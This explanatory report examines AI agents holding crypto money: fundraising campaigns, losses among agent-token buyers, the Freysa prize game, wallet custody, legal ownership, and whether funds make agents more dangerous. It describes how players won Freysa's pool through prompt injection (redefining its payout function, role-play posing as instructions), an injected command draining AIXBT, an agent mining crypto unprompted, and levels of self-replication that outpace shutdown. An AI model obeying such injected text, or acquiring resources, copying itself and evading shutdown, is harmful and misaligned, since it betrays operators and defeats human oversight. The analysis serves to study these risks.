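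The agents also faced obstacles on websites that they wouldn't face with a crypto wallet. Claude models refused to tick a box stating "I am not a robot", and Reddit suspended OpenAI's o1 for being a bot.

In 2026, AI Village repeated the exercise for Doctors Without Borders with much more capable models. The agents built a 29-page campaign site, two games and a promotional video, and raised $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. The donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), listed a goal of $5,000.

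The agents had less human contact this time. Only agents could use the chat, and one complained in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) that the staff limited the unsolicited messages agents could send to people. The agents still relied on human help. One supporter reported broken links and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. A staff member had to correct the agents' belief that the previous year's total was $232.

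Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes most of the drop to the audience. The main donors in 2025 were people who watched the agents, and in 2026 fewer people watched and the idea was no longer new. The two campaigns had different charities and rules, so they can't show what caused the drop, but they make it hard to believe that an agent's skill mainly determines how much people give.

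The donations also added nothing to the agents' own balance, because the 2026 campaign used Every.org, which sends donations straight to the charity. Its form for new fundraisers, such as the one on the page for *Helen Keller International*, includes a warning to organisers that "you will not have access".

Lobstar Wilde's wallet gained over 100 times as much in three days as the 2025 campaign raised in 30 days. The agents differed in many ways, including what they offered the public. A donor to Helen Keller International doesn't get the money back, while someone who buys an agent's token hopes to sell it for more. The agent can also earn a fee on every trade of its token.

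### Who gained and who lost

Yu and colleagues studied the traders who buy tokens from such launches. They began with 1,900 crypto projects that market trackers label as AI and narrowed these to agents that claim to invest money. They measured 11 projects on Solana, including Truth Terminal, each with a publicly traded token and a treasury (the wallet that holds the project's own assets). Their data cover 925,323 wallets that held the tokens, starting in October 2024 and ending with a snapshot in February 2026.

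For each wallet, the researchers counted any rise in the daily balance as a purchase at that day's median price and any fall as a sale, matching sales to the oldest purchases first. They valued unsold tokens at the market price. By this measure, the treasuries had a net gain of $34.3 million and the token holders had a net loss of $191.7 million.

The gains were unevenly spread. About 259,000 wallets made money and 575,000 lost it. The top 1% of the winners, 2,590 wallets, made $1.81 billion, an average of about $700,000 each and 81.4% of all gains. Those figures imply that the winners gained about $2.2 billion in total and the losers lost about $2.4 billion, so the net loss was small compared with the amount that changed hands. The median wallet lost $3.93 on ai16z, the largest project, and one cent on Truth Terminal's GOAT.

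Aiccelerate DAO accounts for $166 million of the net loss, or 87%, but only about 1% of the wallets. Its 9,982 holders lost an average of $16,614, and a single wallet accounts for $56.7 million of the project's losses. Holders in the other ten projects together lost about $26 million, while GOAT holders were $24.1 million ahead. The total net loss is therefore a poor guide to how holders fare with a typical agent.

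Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method also treats gifts as purchases. If a token arrives free when its price is $1 and then falls to 40 cents, it counts as a loss of 60 cents, though the recipient is 40 cents richer. This probably explains why Truth Terminal's treasury shows a loss in their results, even though gifts made up nearly all of its wealth. It could also explain part of Aiccelerate's losses, if insiders received tokens at launch and still held them when the price collapsed. The method also counts wallets rather than people, so a trader with 50 wallets counts 50 times.

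Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm. The researchers compare the pattern of gains to that of pyramid schemes but attribute it to an immature market, and they say they aren't accusing the platforms of engineering losses. The numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they show that an agent's windfall comes largely from people who buy its token, most of whom lose money.

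### How unusual a large windfall is

Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde are famous because they received so much money. A gift of a typical memecoin would be worth far less. Mongardini and Mei collected 34,988 memecoins listed on tracking websites in mid-October 2024, just as GOAT took off. About 5% of the better-known ones had "AI" in their names. Among the coins with a usable price, the median market value was $4,100. A stranger who sent an agent 5% of the supply of a coin with that value would have given it $205 on paper.

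They then followed the prices of 20,327 coins for three months. About a third fell, a third rose and a third didn't trade. Only 707, or 3.5%, more than doubled. These coins could turn a small gift into a large one, but the researchers report that 82.6% of them show signs of manipulation.

That percentage includes coins with direct evidence of manipulation and coins with only warning signs. For 282 coins, they found wash trading, in which the same people buy and sell to each other to fake activity, and for 40 they found the cheap price inflation described above. Some coins showed both, so the total with direct evidence is 311, or 44%. The rest of the 82.6% have only warning signs, most often that ten wallets own more than 30% of the supply, which makes manipulation easy but doesn't prove it. Even if we count only the coins with direct evidence, manipulation is common enough that a sharp rise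 in a memecoin's price is weak evidence that many people want it.

Price rises that promoters organise also tend to be brief. The researchers identified 91 cases in which coins from this group rose sharply within a day and then crashed, with a median rise of 144% and a median fall of 56%. An agent that received such a coin would have had to sell within hours to keep most of the gain.

Tokens linked to agents follow the same pattern on a larger scale. The ones Yu and colleagues tracked fell an average of 93% from their peaks, while SOL fell 54%. In five of the projects, the token's market value is only loosely tied to the money in the agent's treasury.

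| Project | Token's peak | Market value at peak | Highest treasury value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 9 January 2025 | $2.7 billion | $23 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 11 January 2025 | $275 million | $172,000 |
| Vader AI | 2 January 2025 | $143 million | $27,000 |
| Axelrod | 21 May 2025 | $23 million | $2,200 |
| TOPKEK | 14 January 2025 | $2.3 million | $1.4 million |

Axelrod, a trading agent on Virtuals, had a token worth $23 million but never had more than $2,244 to trade with. Across the ten agents for which the study gives such figures, the median peak treasury value was about $430,000. That is a lot for an experiment with a $500 endowment, but these ten are among the most successful of many thousands of agents. The treasuries of the three Virtuals agents all peaked below $28,000.

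The money often doesn't last. By the end of November 2025, ai16z's treasury was down to $138,957. The study lists $17,485 for Truth Terminal on the same date, but this may be the balance of a wallet Ayrey had mostly emptied, since he had moved tokens to a new address that January. AIXBT, an agent that posts trading tips, had 421,080 token holders and a treasury of $3,393.

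## How did Freysa's prize pool grow, and how was it lost?

Freysa, an AI agent, took in money from people who paid for the chance to trick it, whereas Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde became rich because people hoped to profit from their tokens. Freysa opened to the public on 22 November 2024, holding a pool of ether under a public instruction never to give any away. 70% of each player's fee went into the pool, which grew within a week from a reported $3,000 to about $47,000. Then a player persuaded the model that its function for paying money out was the one for taking money in, and it sent that player the whole pool.

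### The rules

The game ran on Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and players paid in ether through a website. Whoever got the agent to approve a transfer won everything in the pool. The pool started at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the project's public code page. The first message cost $10, and each later message cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to $4,500, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024).

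In an email interview that the developers arranged for The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, Freysa said that half of the other 30% of each fee went back to the players and half paid for future rounds. *What Is Freysa (FAI)?*, an explainer from the exchange Crypto.com, adds that the players received their half in FAI, the project's own token.

That refund could end up worth far more than the fee. FAI rose about 6,000-fold between 23 November 2024 and 5 January 2025, according to Plisio's *Freysa AI Explained*. A $10 message earned a $1.50 refund. That much FAI, bought at the November low, was worth about $9,000 on paper at the January peak. By April 2026 the price had fallen 96% from that peak.

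The rules also covered a game that nobody won. After 1,500 messages a timer would start, and the game would end once an hour passed without a new message. The last person to write would get 10% of the pool, and all the players would share the rest in proportion to how many messages they had sent, according to Starlog's *Freysa*. So if the game reached 1,500 messages, the players would have received the money even if the model had refused every request.

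### What the model decided and what the contract enforced

A smart contract collected the fees and held the pool. Language models are too large to run on a blockchain, so the model ran elsewhere. It read each new message along with earlier ones, then called one of two functions, approveTransfer or rejectTransfer. If it approved, the contract paid the whole pool to the message's sender.

| Rule | What enforced it |
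|---|---|
| Every message costs a fee, which rises each time | Smart contract |
| 70% of the fee goes into the pool | Smart contract |
| An approval pays out the whole pool | Smart contract |
| Never approve a payout | The model's instructions |

Only the last rule protected the money, and it was a few sentences of English. The instructions read, "Under no circumstances agree to give people money", and added that Freysa would fail if it did. They also told the model to assume that a financial team would act on its decision. In fact, the payment was automatic. As Starlog points out, no person reviewed the decision and no second signature was needed.

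The contract could check that a player had paid the right fee, because payments appear on the ledger, but not whether the model had a good reason to approve a transfer. It therefore couldn't distinguish an approval that a player obtained by trickery from any other.

### How 482 messages produced $47,000

If the first fee is f and each fee is a fraction g higher than the last, then

**nth fee = f × (1 + g)^(n − 1)**

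The first N fees form a geometric series, which adds up to

**total fees = f × ((1 + g)^N − 1) / g**

and the pool holds its starting amount plus 70% of that total. With f = $10 and g = 0.0078, the fee doubles about every 89 messages. The table shows what these rules predict.

| Messages sent | Latest fee | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $3,007 |
| 100 | $22 | $4,054 |
| 200 | $47 | $6,348 |
| 300 | $102 | $11,335 |
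| 400 | $222 | $22,182 |
| 482 | $420 | $40,073 |

Most of the prize pool's growth came late. The first 241 messages, half of the total, brought in 13% of the fees, while the last 100 brought in 55%.

The reported prize was 13.19 ETH, which The Block valued at $47,316.05, 18% more than the formula predicts. Ether's price probably explains part of the gap. The formula gives a last fee of $420, but The Block reported $449.22, and Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, reported $444.36. Both reported fees are 6% to 7% higher than the prediction, and ether rose by roughly that much during the game. If the contract set its prices in ether at the start, every dollar figure would have risen with the exchange rate.

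A 7% rise would raise the predicted pool to about $43,000, still leaving more than $4,000 unexplained. The organisers may have put in more than $3,000, or the pool may have received more than 70% of the fees. Someone could also have sent ether directly to the pool, though no report mentions any such transfer.

Reports differ more sharply on how expensive the messages became. The Decoder reported that fees "eventually reached $4,500" and that the average message cost $418.93. But $4,500 was the cap, and a fee rising 0.78% per message would not have reached it until message 788, 306 messages after the game ended. The average can't be right either, because 482 messages at $418.93 would have cost players about $202,000 and put $141,000 into the pool. The formula gives an average of about $110. It also gives a price within a dollar of $418.93 for the final message, so The Decoder probably reported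 the last fee as the average.

The fee for a message was capped at $4,500, but the pool had no cap. If players had kept paying without a winner, the pool would have passed $400,000 by the time the fee reached its cap, and would have held about $2.7 million by message 1,500. The agent's starting balance of $3,000 would therefore have been a poor guide to how much it might soon hold.

### How the winner took the pool

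The 195 players tried many approaches, including posing as security auditors and making emotional or philosophical appeals. One argued that releasing the money would build trust between humans and AI. The model turned down 481 messages.

The 482nd message came from a user called p0pular.eth, who made it look like the start of a new session. The user redefined the two functions so that approving a transfer meant accepting money and rejecting one meant refusing to pay it out, then offered to contribute $100. The model called approveTransfer to accept the contribution, and the contract sent the user 13.19 ETH in a payment that nobody could reverse.

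The $100 was only a pretext. The winning message cost about $450 to send, and the prize was about 105 times that amount. Plisio dates the win to 30 November, but The Block reported it early on 29 November.

The player's message left Freysa's instruction in place and even repeated that its job was to protect the treasury. Under the message's false definitions, approving the transfer was consistent with that job. A more emphatic ban on giving money away might not have helped, because the ban depended on the model correctly identifying which of its actions gave money away, and a stranger's message was able to mislead it about that.

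This happened with a 2024 model, and newer ones are harder to fool. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), two recent Claude models operating a crypto wallet resisted most of the malicious instructions planted in their tasks, but both proposed a deposit to a fake service. A separate check can stop a payment even when the model has been deceived. In *APort Vault* (2026), a later contest with fixed prizes, nobody won the $5,000 top prize, which was for a level where payments needed authorisation from outside the model.

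### Why a growing balance attracts attacks

Each failed message increased the prize for the next attempt. The conversation was public, so later players could also learn from the approaches that had failed.

But the attempts became more expensive too. For someone who cares only about money, an attempt is worth making if

**chance of success × prize > cost of the attempt**

At the start, a player paid $10 for a chance at $3,000 and needed odds better than 1 in 300 to expect a profit. By the end, the fee had risen faster than the prize, so a player paid about $450 for a chance at about $47,000 and needed odds better than 1 in 105. These figures leave out the token refund, which lowered the real cost. People kept playing despite the higher fees, and by the formula, each of the last 82 messages cost more than $220.

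Most agents don't charge the people who try to manipulate them. Anyone on X could beg Lobstar Wilde for money just by writing a post. When an attempt takes so little effort, a larger balance makes attacks worth trying even if they are much less likely to succeed.

Suppose writing a message takes a dollar's worth of effort, and one message in 100,000 would trick an agent into sending its whole balance. If the agent holds $500, each message earns an attacker half a cent on average, so attacking isn't worth the effort. If a stranger then gives the agent tokens that could be sold for $1 million, each message earns $10 on average. The agent is now a profitable target, even though it is no easier to fool. An operator who tested it with $500 would have no reason to expect this change.

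The size of a balance also matters more when one decision can move all of it. Freysa could only approve or reject a payout of the entire pool, so its first wrong decision, after 481 correct ones, lost all of the money.

The game probably exaggerates how many attacks an ordinary wallet would attract, because the organisers advertised the prize, published the instructions and invited people to break them. According to Starlog, they noted on their code page that safety developers routinely defeat instructions of this kind. The game was supposed to end with a payout, so the operator didn't lose money it had meant to keep. The project had put up about $3,000, and by the formula its 15% share of the fees came to about $7,900.

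Freysa also had no plans for the money. Its two functions gave it no way to rent a server or hire anyone, however large the pool. When The Block asked what it would spend money on, the reply called blockchains its "only path to sovereign currency" but named nothing it would buy. The game is good evidence that strangers can multiply an agent's balance within days and that one of them can then take it, but it offers little evidence about what an agent would do with a large sum of its own.

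### Later rounds

The developers ran four more rounds over the next few months, then a much larger one that began in February 2025. Act II repeated the original task, and each later round set a new task.

| Round | What players had to do | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Act II | Get Freysa to release the money | $12,920 |
| Act III | Get Freysa to say "I love you" | $20,843 |
| Meme Engine | Write the best entry for a guide to memes | $15,632 |
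| Encyclopedia Galactica | Write entries for a store of essential knowledge | $6,842 |
| Act IV | Own an influential AI "Twin" | More than $200,000 |

Act II kept the 70% share but lowered the maximum fee from $4,500 to $20, because the cost of Act I had scared people off. Each message therefore added at most $14 to the pool. Even if the organisers again put in $3,000, players must have sent at least about 700 messages to bring it to $12,920, well above the 482 sent in Act I for a much larger prize. Each attempt was also much better value, since the final prize was about 650 times the maximum fee, compared with 105 times in Act I.

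The Block reported that the winner of Act II used a method similar to the first winner's. Plisio instead says the winner sent a large number of role-play messages, which the model eventually treated as an update to its instructions. In both accounts, the model treated the player's text as if it were the operator's instructions.

In Act III, the developers hid Freysa's instructions at first and revealed them gradually over seven days. Players had five messages to evoke a feeling of love in the model and get it to say so. The pool received 80% of the fees, which could rise to $200 per message. The rules awarded more than $20,000 if the model said three words, without requiring it to approve a payment, so an instruction never to transfer money would not have protected the pool.

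The winner of the Meme Engine, a round meant to reward creativity, submitted a nonsense phrase formatted as a system command, which triggered the game's testing code, according to Alea Research. Encyclopedia Galactica drew 145 players and 880 interactions. These two rounds and the first three acts paid out more than $103,000 in total, according to figures onchainlu collected in *Freysa* in February 2025.

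The project also added a second model, called a "guardian angel", to screen messages for manipulation before Freysa answered them. It's unclear which rounds this second model covered, so the players' wins don't show how well it worked.

By early 2025, Freysa was receiving donations as well as fees. Alea Research reports that supporters donated $10 million in FAI, the project's own token, to Freysa's grants fund, including $500,000 from one person. The total was nearly 100 times what the first five rounds had paid out. But FAI's price fell from about $0.027 in mid-February 2025 to $0.003 in April 2026, so a fund that kept its FAI throughout that period would have lost almost 90% of its paper value.

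Act IV, which began on 22 February 2025, replaced attacks on Freysa with a contest between AI Twins. Each player paid 0.1 ETH, later 0.09, to enter a Twin that represented them on a private social network. More than 1,200 Twins debated and voted there while their owners watched. According to Bankless' *Freysa Act IV*, a Twin scored points for influencing the others, inviting new players and doing routine tasks such as collecting a daily allowance. Plisio reports that the prizes went to the most successful Twins rather than to a single winner, though it is unclear how much each received.

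Because the money was now tied to a points table instead of a single decision, players looked for ways to raise their scores. Well-known crypto figures took an early lead by referring their followers, and other players complained that this was unfair. Some players rewrote their Twin's profile to change how it posted. Rumours also spread that a hacker had got into the private network and was steering the debates, but the developers never confirmed a break-in while the game was being reported on.

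## Who controls an AI account's money, and what could an agent do with it?

A smart contract held Freysa's prize pool and paid it out when the model approved. Andy Ayrey and people he chose controlled Truth Terminal's wallet, whereas Lobstar Wilde could send its tokens without anyone's approval. None of the three models owned the money linked to its name, because an AI can't legally own property. Money can make an agent more dangerous, especially if the agent can spend it freely and people can no longer switch the agent off.

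### Five ways to hold the keys

Custody refers to who holds a wallet's private keys. It determines who can spend the money, who can stop the spending, and who can regain access after losing a key.

| What holds the keys | Who can spend | Who can stop the spending | Who can recover the funds after losing a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | The operator, and the agent if it has a copy | The operator, by moving the money or switching off the agent | The operator, from a backup |
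| Several signers | Any group of the required size | Enough signers who refuse | The other signers, if enough keys remain |
| A company | The company, normally on its customer's instructions | The company, or a court that orders it to | The customer, after proving their identity |
| A smart contract | Anyone who meets the conditions in its code | Only someone the code empowers | Only someone the code empowers |
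| Sealed hardware | The program running inside | Whoever can switch off the machine | Usually nobody, unless the program makes a backup |

An operator who wants an agent to pay for things without asking can give it a copy of the key. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of AI agents that use blockchains, warn that such agents often need their users' private keys, which makes them a target for attackers. An attacker who can get the agent to obey commands may not need to steal the key. Marino and Juels mention an attack on AIXBT, the agent that posts trading tips, in which an injected command made it send away $100,000 worth of ether.

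A multi-signature wallet divides this power among several signers. It has n keys and requires k signatures for each payment, so n − k + 1 signers can block a payment by refusing to sign. The group can still spend the money after losing up to n − k keys. With three keys and two required signatures, any two signers can make or block a payment, and the group can lose one key without losing access to the money.

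The agent's control over the money depends on how many of those keys it has. If it has one of the three and two people have the others, it needs a person's agreement to spend, but the two people can spend without it. If it has two, the person with the third can't stop it from spending. Allen and colleagues report that decentralized autonomous organizations, which pool money in smart contracts and vote on its use, often keep their treasuries in multi-signature wallets with trusted signers. People have therefore often stayed in charge of the money even in groups that set out to replace managers with code.

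A company that holds the keys to a customer's wallet can refuse a payment, and a court can order it to. Marino and Juels therefore count such wallets among the few places where authorities can control cryptocurrency. The customer depends on the company staying honest and solvent.

Some companies offer a narrower service. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains (2026)* describes one, Turnkey, which keeps keys in isolated hardware and signs transactions on request. The agent never sees the key, and the service can check the amount and destination of each payment before signing. The agent can still spend without a person's approval, but only within rules that its mistakes can't change.

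Who controls the money in a smart contract depends on how its author wrote it. Freysa's contract gave nobody a veto. Other contracts let an administrator pause payments or replace the code, and whoever holds the administrator's key is then the real custodian, even if the project is described as decentralized.

### A key that its makers cannot see

Under all these arrangements, outsiders cannot tell whether a person or a model made a given payment. An operator can promise to delete their copy of a key, but nobody can check that they did.

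A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that runs a program in isolation, so even the machine's owner can't read the program's secrets or alter it while it runs. The hardware can also issue a signed certificate identifying the program. In 2024, people from the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain groups Teleport and Flashbots used a TEE to build TEE_HEE, an agent with an X account and an Ethereum wallet. They wanted to prove that no human was posting or paying in its name.

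The program created the wallet's private key inside the TEE and never released it, so the creators couldn't spend the agent's ether. After seven days, the program released the X account's login details, which let the creators take the account back. They could also switch off the one machine the program ran on at any time.

This arrangement let the creators stop the spending but not spend the money themselves, although the two powers normally go together. Switching off the machine can also make the money permanently unusable, if the machine holds the only copy of the key and the key doesn't survive. Little is lost when the wallet is nearly empty, but if strangers had sent it $1 million, switching off the agent could have lost all of it, and an operator who hoped to get some of that money would have had a reason to delay the shutdown.

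A sealed key also protects against fewer people than it may seem to. Allen and colleagues point out that users must trust the manufacturer to have built the hardware as promised and kept no copy of its key. The machine's operator may be able to return the program to an earlier state, erasing anything it has stored since. A TEE also doesn't stop misleading text from reaching the model through ordinary channels, so a player could have tricked Freysa just as easily if its key had been inside one.

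Nous Research calls an agent without such a certificate "just a sophisticated puppet". But the certificate shows only that nobody has interfered with the program since it started. The creators still chose the model, wrote the code and decided what the agent would do every half hour.

### Who owns a gift to an AI?

Anyone who has a wallet's private key can spend the money in it, whether or not they have a legal right to it. For example, a thief who copies the key can empty the wallet without owning the money.

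Only a legal person, such as a human or a company, can own property, make contracts or be sued. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, note that legal systems do not currently recognize AI software as an independent legal actor, and usually hold its developers or operators liable for harm. They cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers.

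So money "given to an AI" must belong to someone else. The owner depends on the giver's intent and on local law. If the giver meant to support the project, the operator is the obvious owner. Andreessen accepted this when he said that paying Truth Terminal amounted to paying Ayrey. If the giver meant the software itself to own the money, the gift has no valid recipient, and the money may still belong to the giver.

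Strangers who send memecoins usually don't say what they intend. The operator can leave the tokens alone, but an operator who sells them and keeps the proceeds is acting as their owner and will have trouble denying ownership later, for instance to a tax office.

Operators can make the legal position clearer by putting the money into a structure such as a trust. Trustees own the money but must use it for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose, and their personal creditors generally can't take it. An AI can't be a trustee. It also can't be an ordinary beneficiary, because a beneficiary has to be able to enforce the trust. US states make an exception for pets by letting a person enforce the trust on the animal's behalf. A trust for an AI would need a similar exception, or a purpose that the law accepts, such as research.

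A company is a legal person, so it can own the wallet. Its directors decide how to spend the money and can let software make payments in the company's name. The company, not the operator, is normally liable for the company's debts, but its shareholders receive whatever remains when it closes. If the operator owns all the shares, whatever is left of the gift still goes to the operator.

A foundation usually has no shareholders, and its board must use its assets for a stated purpose. This makes it harder for the operator to take the money, though a board made up of the operator's friends may not stop him. Ayrey compared his planned foundation for Truth Terminal to a guardianship. The comparison is loose because a guardian manages property owned by the person in their care, and Truth Terminal would own nothing.

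None of these structures changes who holds the key. If trustees let an agent hold the only copy, they own money they can't access. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* lists legal responsibility among the problems blockchains do not solve.

Qu and colleagues discuss a limited form of legal personality for agents that support themselves. Someone could then sue or fine the agent, and the law could require it to carry insurance. They warn that people might arrange harm and leave the agent to take the blame. They would therefore let authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds, and would keep the people who deploy it or profit from it liable. Freezing or seizing the funds depends on who holds the keys. A court can order a company to hand over a customer's coins, but it can't take ether from a wallet whose only key is in sealed hardware.

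Regulators also have trouble finding the person to regulate. According to Allen and colleagues, US guidance from 2019 brought crypto mixers, services that blend users' coins to hide where they came from, under the rules for money transmitters. That guidance underlies the prosecution of a developer of the mixer Tornado Cash. The argument in such cases is that someone who maintains a service is running a business, not merely writing code. When an agent sets up and runs services by itself, it is unclear who the operator is. *Toward Web 4.0 (2026)*, which classifies systems that combine agents with blockchains, lists the legal framework for such agents as an open problem.

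### Does money make an agent more dangerous?

The case for worrying about a rich agent has four premises:

1. An agent can receive money that its operator didn't plan for.
2. It can spend that money.
3. Money buys computing power and human help.
4. Computing power and human help widen what the agent can do, including the harm it can cause.

If all four are true, a stranger's gift makes an agent more dangerous even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

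**Receiving.** Agents can receive money as gifts, as Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde show, although most will never be famous enough to attract them. An agent might also get money by mining cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow (2025)*, a technical report from a team linked to Alibaba, describes an agent that did this during training without being told to.

Gifts matter here because earning a living is hard. Qu and colleagues define an agent as self-funding when

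**expected revenue ≥ cost of operation**

where the cost covers running the model, paying for tools and servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. They cite a builder who reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts in a week and earned about $200, or roughly 10 cents a post. They also cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which leading agents succeeded 2.5% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but none of the six agents in the 2026 OpenLife experiment earned enough to keep going either.

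An agent with savings can fail this test for a long time. If it has G dollars, costs C a day to run and earns R a day, with R less than C, then

**days until the money runs out = G / (C − R)**

Qu and colleagues mention one model that, according to its developer, costs about $1 an hour to run, or $24 a day. An agent that cost this much and earned $4 a day would use up a $500 endowment in 25 days. Another $20,000 from selling tokens donated by a stranger would keep it running for about 1,000 more days. A large enough gift can therefore sustain an agent for years without a profit, even though the inability to turn a profit is a common reason for doubting that agents will sustain themselves.

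Whether an agent can spend an account's money depends on who controls the wallet. Lobstar Wilde could spend freely, while Freysa could only send all its money to one player. Truth Terminal couldn't sign transactions at first, although Qu and colleagues describe it as a chatbot that managed its own wallet.

An agent that can't sign transactions may still be able to influence how money is used by persuading someone who can sign, as Truth Terminal did with Ayrey. This is a much weaker power than holding a key, because the person can refuse.

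**Buying computing power and help.** The third premise is partly true. Qu and colleagues say that OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many language models, accepts cryptocurrency. Some cloud services do too. Qu and colleagues also point to RentAHuman, a website where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world.

But a seller can also require proof of identity. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models managed many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside computers, such as renting a server, but not the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. Those tests used older models, and today's may get further. A larger balance doesn't directly get an agent past an identity check, though an agent with money could look for a seller that doesn't check or a person willing to help.

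An agent that runs on a company's model also depends on that company, which can close the agent's account. The agent can pay for access but can't buy the model. An agent built on an open model, which anyone can download, can move to any rented machine with enough capacity.

An agent could spend money on computing power, which would let it run for longer or run more copies of itself. At $1 an hour per copy, $20,000 pays for one copy for more than two years, or 100 copies for just over eight days. The agent could also hire people to do things that software can't, like collecting a parcel or attending a meeting.

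The gains have limits. A hundred copies of a model that can't do a task may all fail at it. Qu and colleagues point out that agents tend to build on their own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spread through a long project, and paying for a longer project doesn't fix that. Some agents also have no way to use extra resources, as was the case with Freysa.

The fourth premise is therefore true of agents that are already competent and have general tools, and such agents are becoming more common. Even then, money mostly lets an agent do more of what it was already going to do. A gift may do no harm if the agent reliably behaves well, but if the agent behaves badly once in a thousand tasks, paying for many more tasks is likely to lead to more bad behavior.

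Money could also change what the agent tries to do. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent rewarded for revenue may discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developers never intended that. A large gift would reduce an agent's need to earn, but an agent told to grow its balance would keep trying however much it had.

### What agents have bought so far

There is little public evidence of agents using their own money to expand. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues acknowledged that no agent was fully self-sovereign, meaning able to fund itself, copy itself and adapt without human involvement. They also observed that most crypto agents relied on one source of income, usually memecoins. *Toward Web 4.0*, published a month later, places self-funding agents in one of the emptiest parts of its classification.

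OpenLife comes closest to an agent buying its own computing power, because its agents paid for each call to the language model. But the researchers set up that arrangement and kept it funded. The agents influenced how fast they spent the money but didn't find a supplier or negotiate a price.

In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the agents chose which data to buy, but the researchers set the tasks and budgets. Lobstar Wilde had more freedom and more money than any of these agents. But it used the tools its operator, Nik Pash, had provided to buy tokens and give them away, and nothing in Pash's description of events suggests that it tried to rent a server or copy itself.

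RentAHuman shows that a market for hiring people exists, but not how often an agent, rather than the person behind it, decides to hire someone, or whose money pays for the work.

In all the well-documented cases, a human set up the wallet, the tools and the machine, and the agent chose some of the purchases. That is reassuring about what has happened so far, but it is weaker evidence about what agents could do. Few people have given a highly capable agent a large balance, general-purpose tools and no supervision, and anyone who did so in secret would not have published the results.

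### Three kinds of harm

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency creates kinds of AI harm that don't arise when agents use ordinary money, and they name three.

In the paper's main hypothetical example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. The first harm, which the paper calls Autonomy, is that no bank stands between the agent and its victims, so there may be nobody who can halt the payments. Since most smart contracts are permanent, the scheme can also keep collecting money after the agent has stopped running.

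The second is Anonymity. The blockchain shows the scheme's address but not who or what created it, so investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent and shut it down, or to tell whether an AI was involved. That would also make it hard to know how common such schemes are, and therefore how much effort to put into preventing them.

The third, automaticity, could help an agent find helpers. A smart contract can hold a reward and release it when someone meets its conditions, so a helper doesn't need to trust the agent or even know that it is an agent. An agent could use this to recruit criminals, or to buy servers from an honest company that didn't know who the customer was.

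Automaticity has the clearest technical limit of the three. The contract removes the need to trust the buyer, but it can release the reward only if it can verify that someone did the work. It can easily confirm a payment recorded on the same blockchain. To verify work in the physical world, it needs a reliable outside source of information, and somebody has to trust that source.

Marino and Juels raise three objections to their own view. The first is that blockchains are easier to control than their argument implies. Criminals and agents often have to convert crypto into ordinary money through exchanges that can identify them. Issuers can freeze some stablecoins, and investigators can trace payments on the public ledger. Marino and Juels accept that these controls make the harms milder, and say their proposed safeguards use them.

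This objection is strong for an agent that needs dollars in a bank account, but weaker for one that only buys computing power from a seller who accepts crypto, because that agent never has to use an exchange.

The second objection is that people have exaggerated the risk that AI will make serious mistakes, serve criminals or pursue goals its makers didn't intend. If so, the risks from agents with wallets are smaller too. Marino and Juels consider this view reasonable and don't try to refute it. Their argument is about how cryptocurrency makes an unsafe agent more dangerous, so it gives little reason to fear a safe one.

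The third objection is that people already commit these crimes with cryptocurrency, and were running pyramid schemes on blockchains long before agents could. Marino and Juels reply that agents can act on a larger scale, make errors of their own, and seek money as a means to some other goal.

That reply supports the view that agents could make known harms much worse, but it doesn't quite establish that the harms are new in kind. The incidents they open with are Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift, the attack on AIXBT and the agent that mined cryptocurrency. Human traders also send money to the wrong people and fall for attacks. The mining incident least resembles ordinary crypto crime, and that agent's developers hadn't given it a wallet to misuse. In practice, whether the harms are new matters less than whether existing defences work against agents, since those defences mostly depend on a human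 somewhere fearing arrest.

### Does a wallet make an agent autonomous?

Companies that sell wallets for agents sometimes claim that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and survive on its own. In a survey from the university-led Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), Allen and colleagues list this as a misconception about AI and crypto.

Autonomy can mean two things for an AI agent. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following a fixed script. It has execution autonomy if outsiders can't tamper with it or shut it down. Modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but little execution autonomy, because whoever runs the servers can turn them off. A wallet lets an agent pay without waiting for a person to approve. This is automation, which ordinary financial services can also offer, and it doesn't increase either kind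 of autonomy.

Qu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They divide the path to self-sovereignty into four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools that a sponsor pays for | End the program or cancel its accounts |
| 2 | Pay its own costs | Shut down the machine it runs on |
| 3 | Copy itself to new machines | Shut down copies faster than it makes them |
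| 4 | Also change its own methods and code | As at level 3, but it adapts to their attempts |

Money alone takes an agent only from the first level to the second, where shutting down its machine still stops it, whatever its balance. The third level requires copies on machines that no single person controls. The group of copies survives if new ones appear faster than people can remove the old ones.

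A large balance helps an agent win that race, since each copy costs money to run. But it can't win on money alone if every host demands identification or responds quickly to complaints. If all the copies depend on one wallet and the developer also has its key, the developer can cut off their funding by emptying it. If each copy has its own wallet, emptying one doesn't cut off the rest. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets to come first, because developers want a share of the income.

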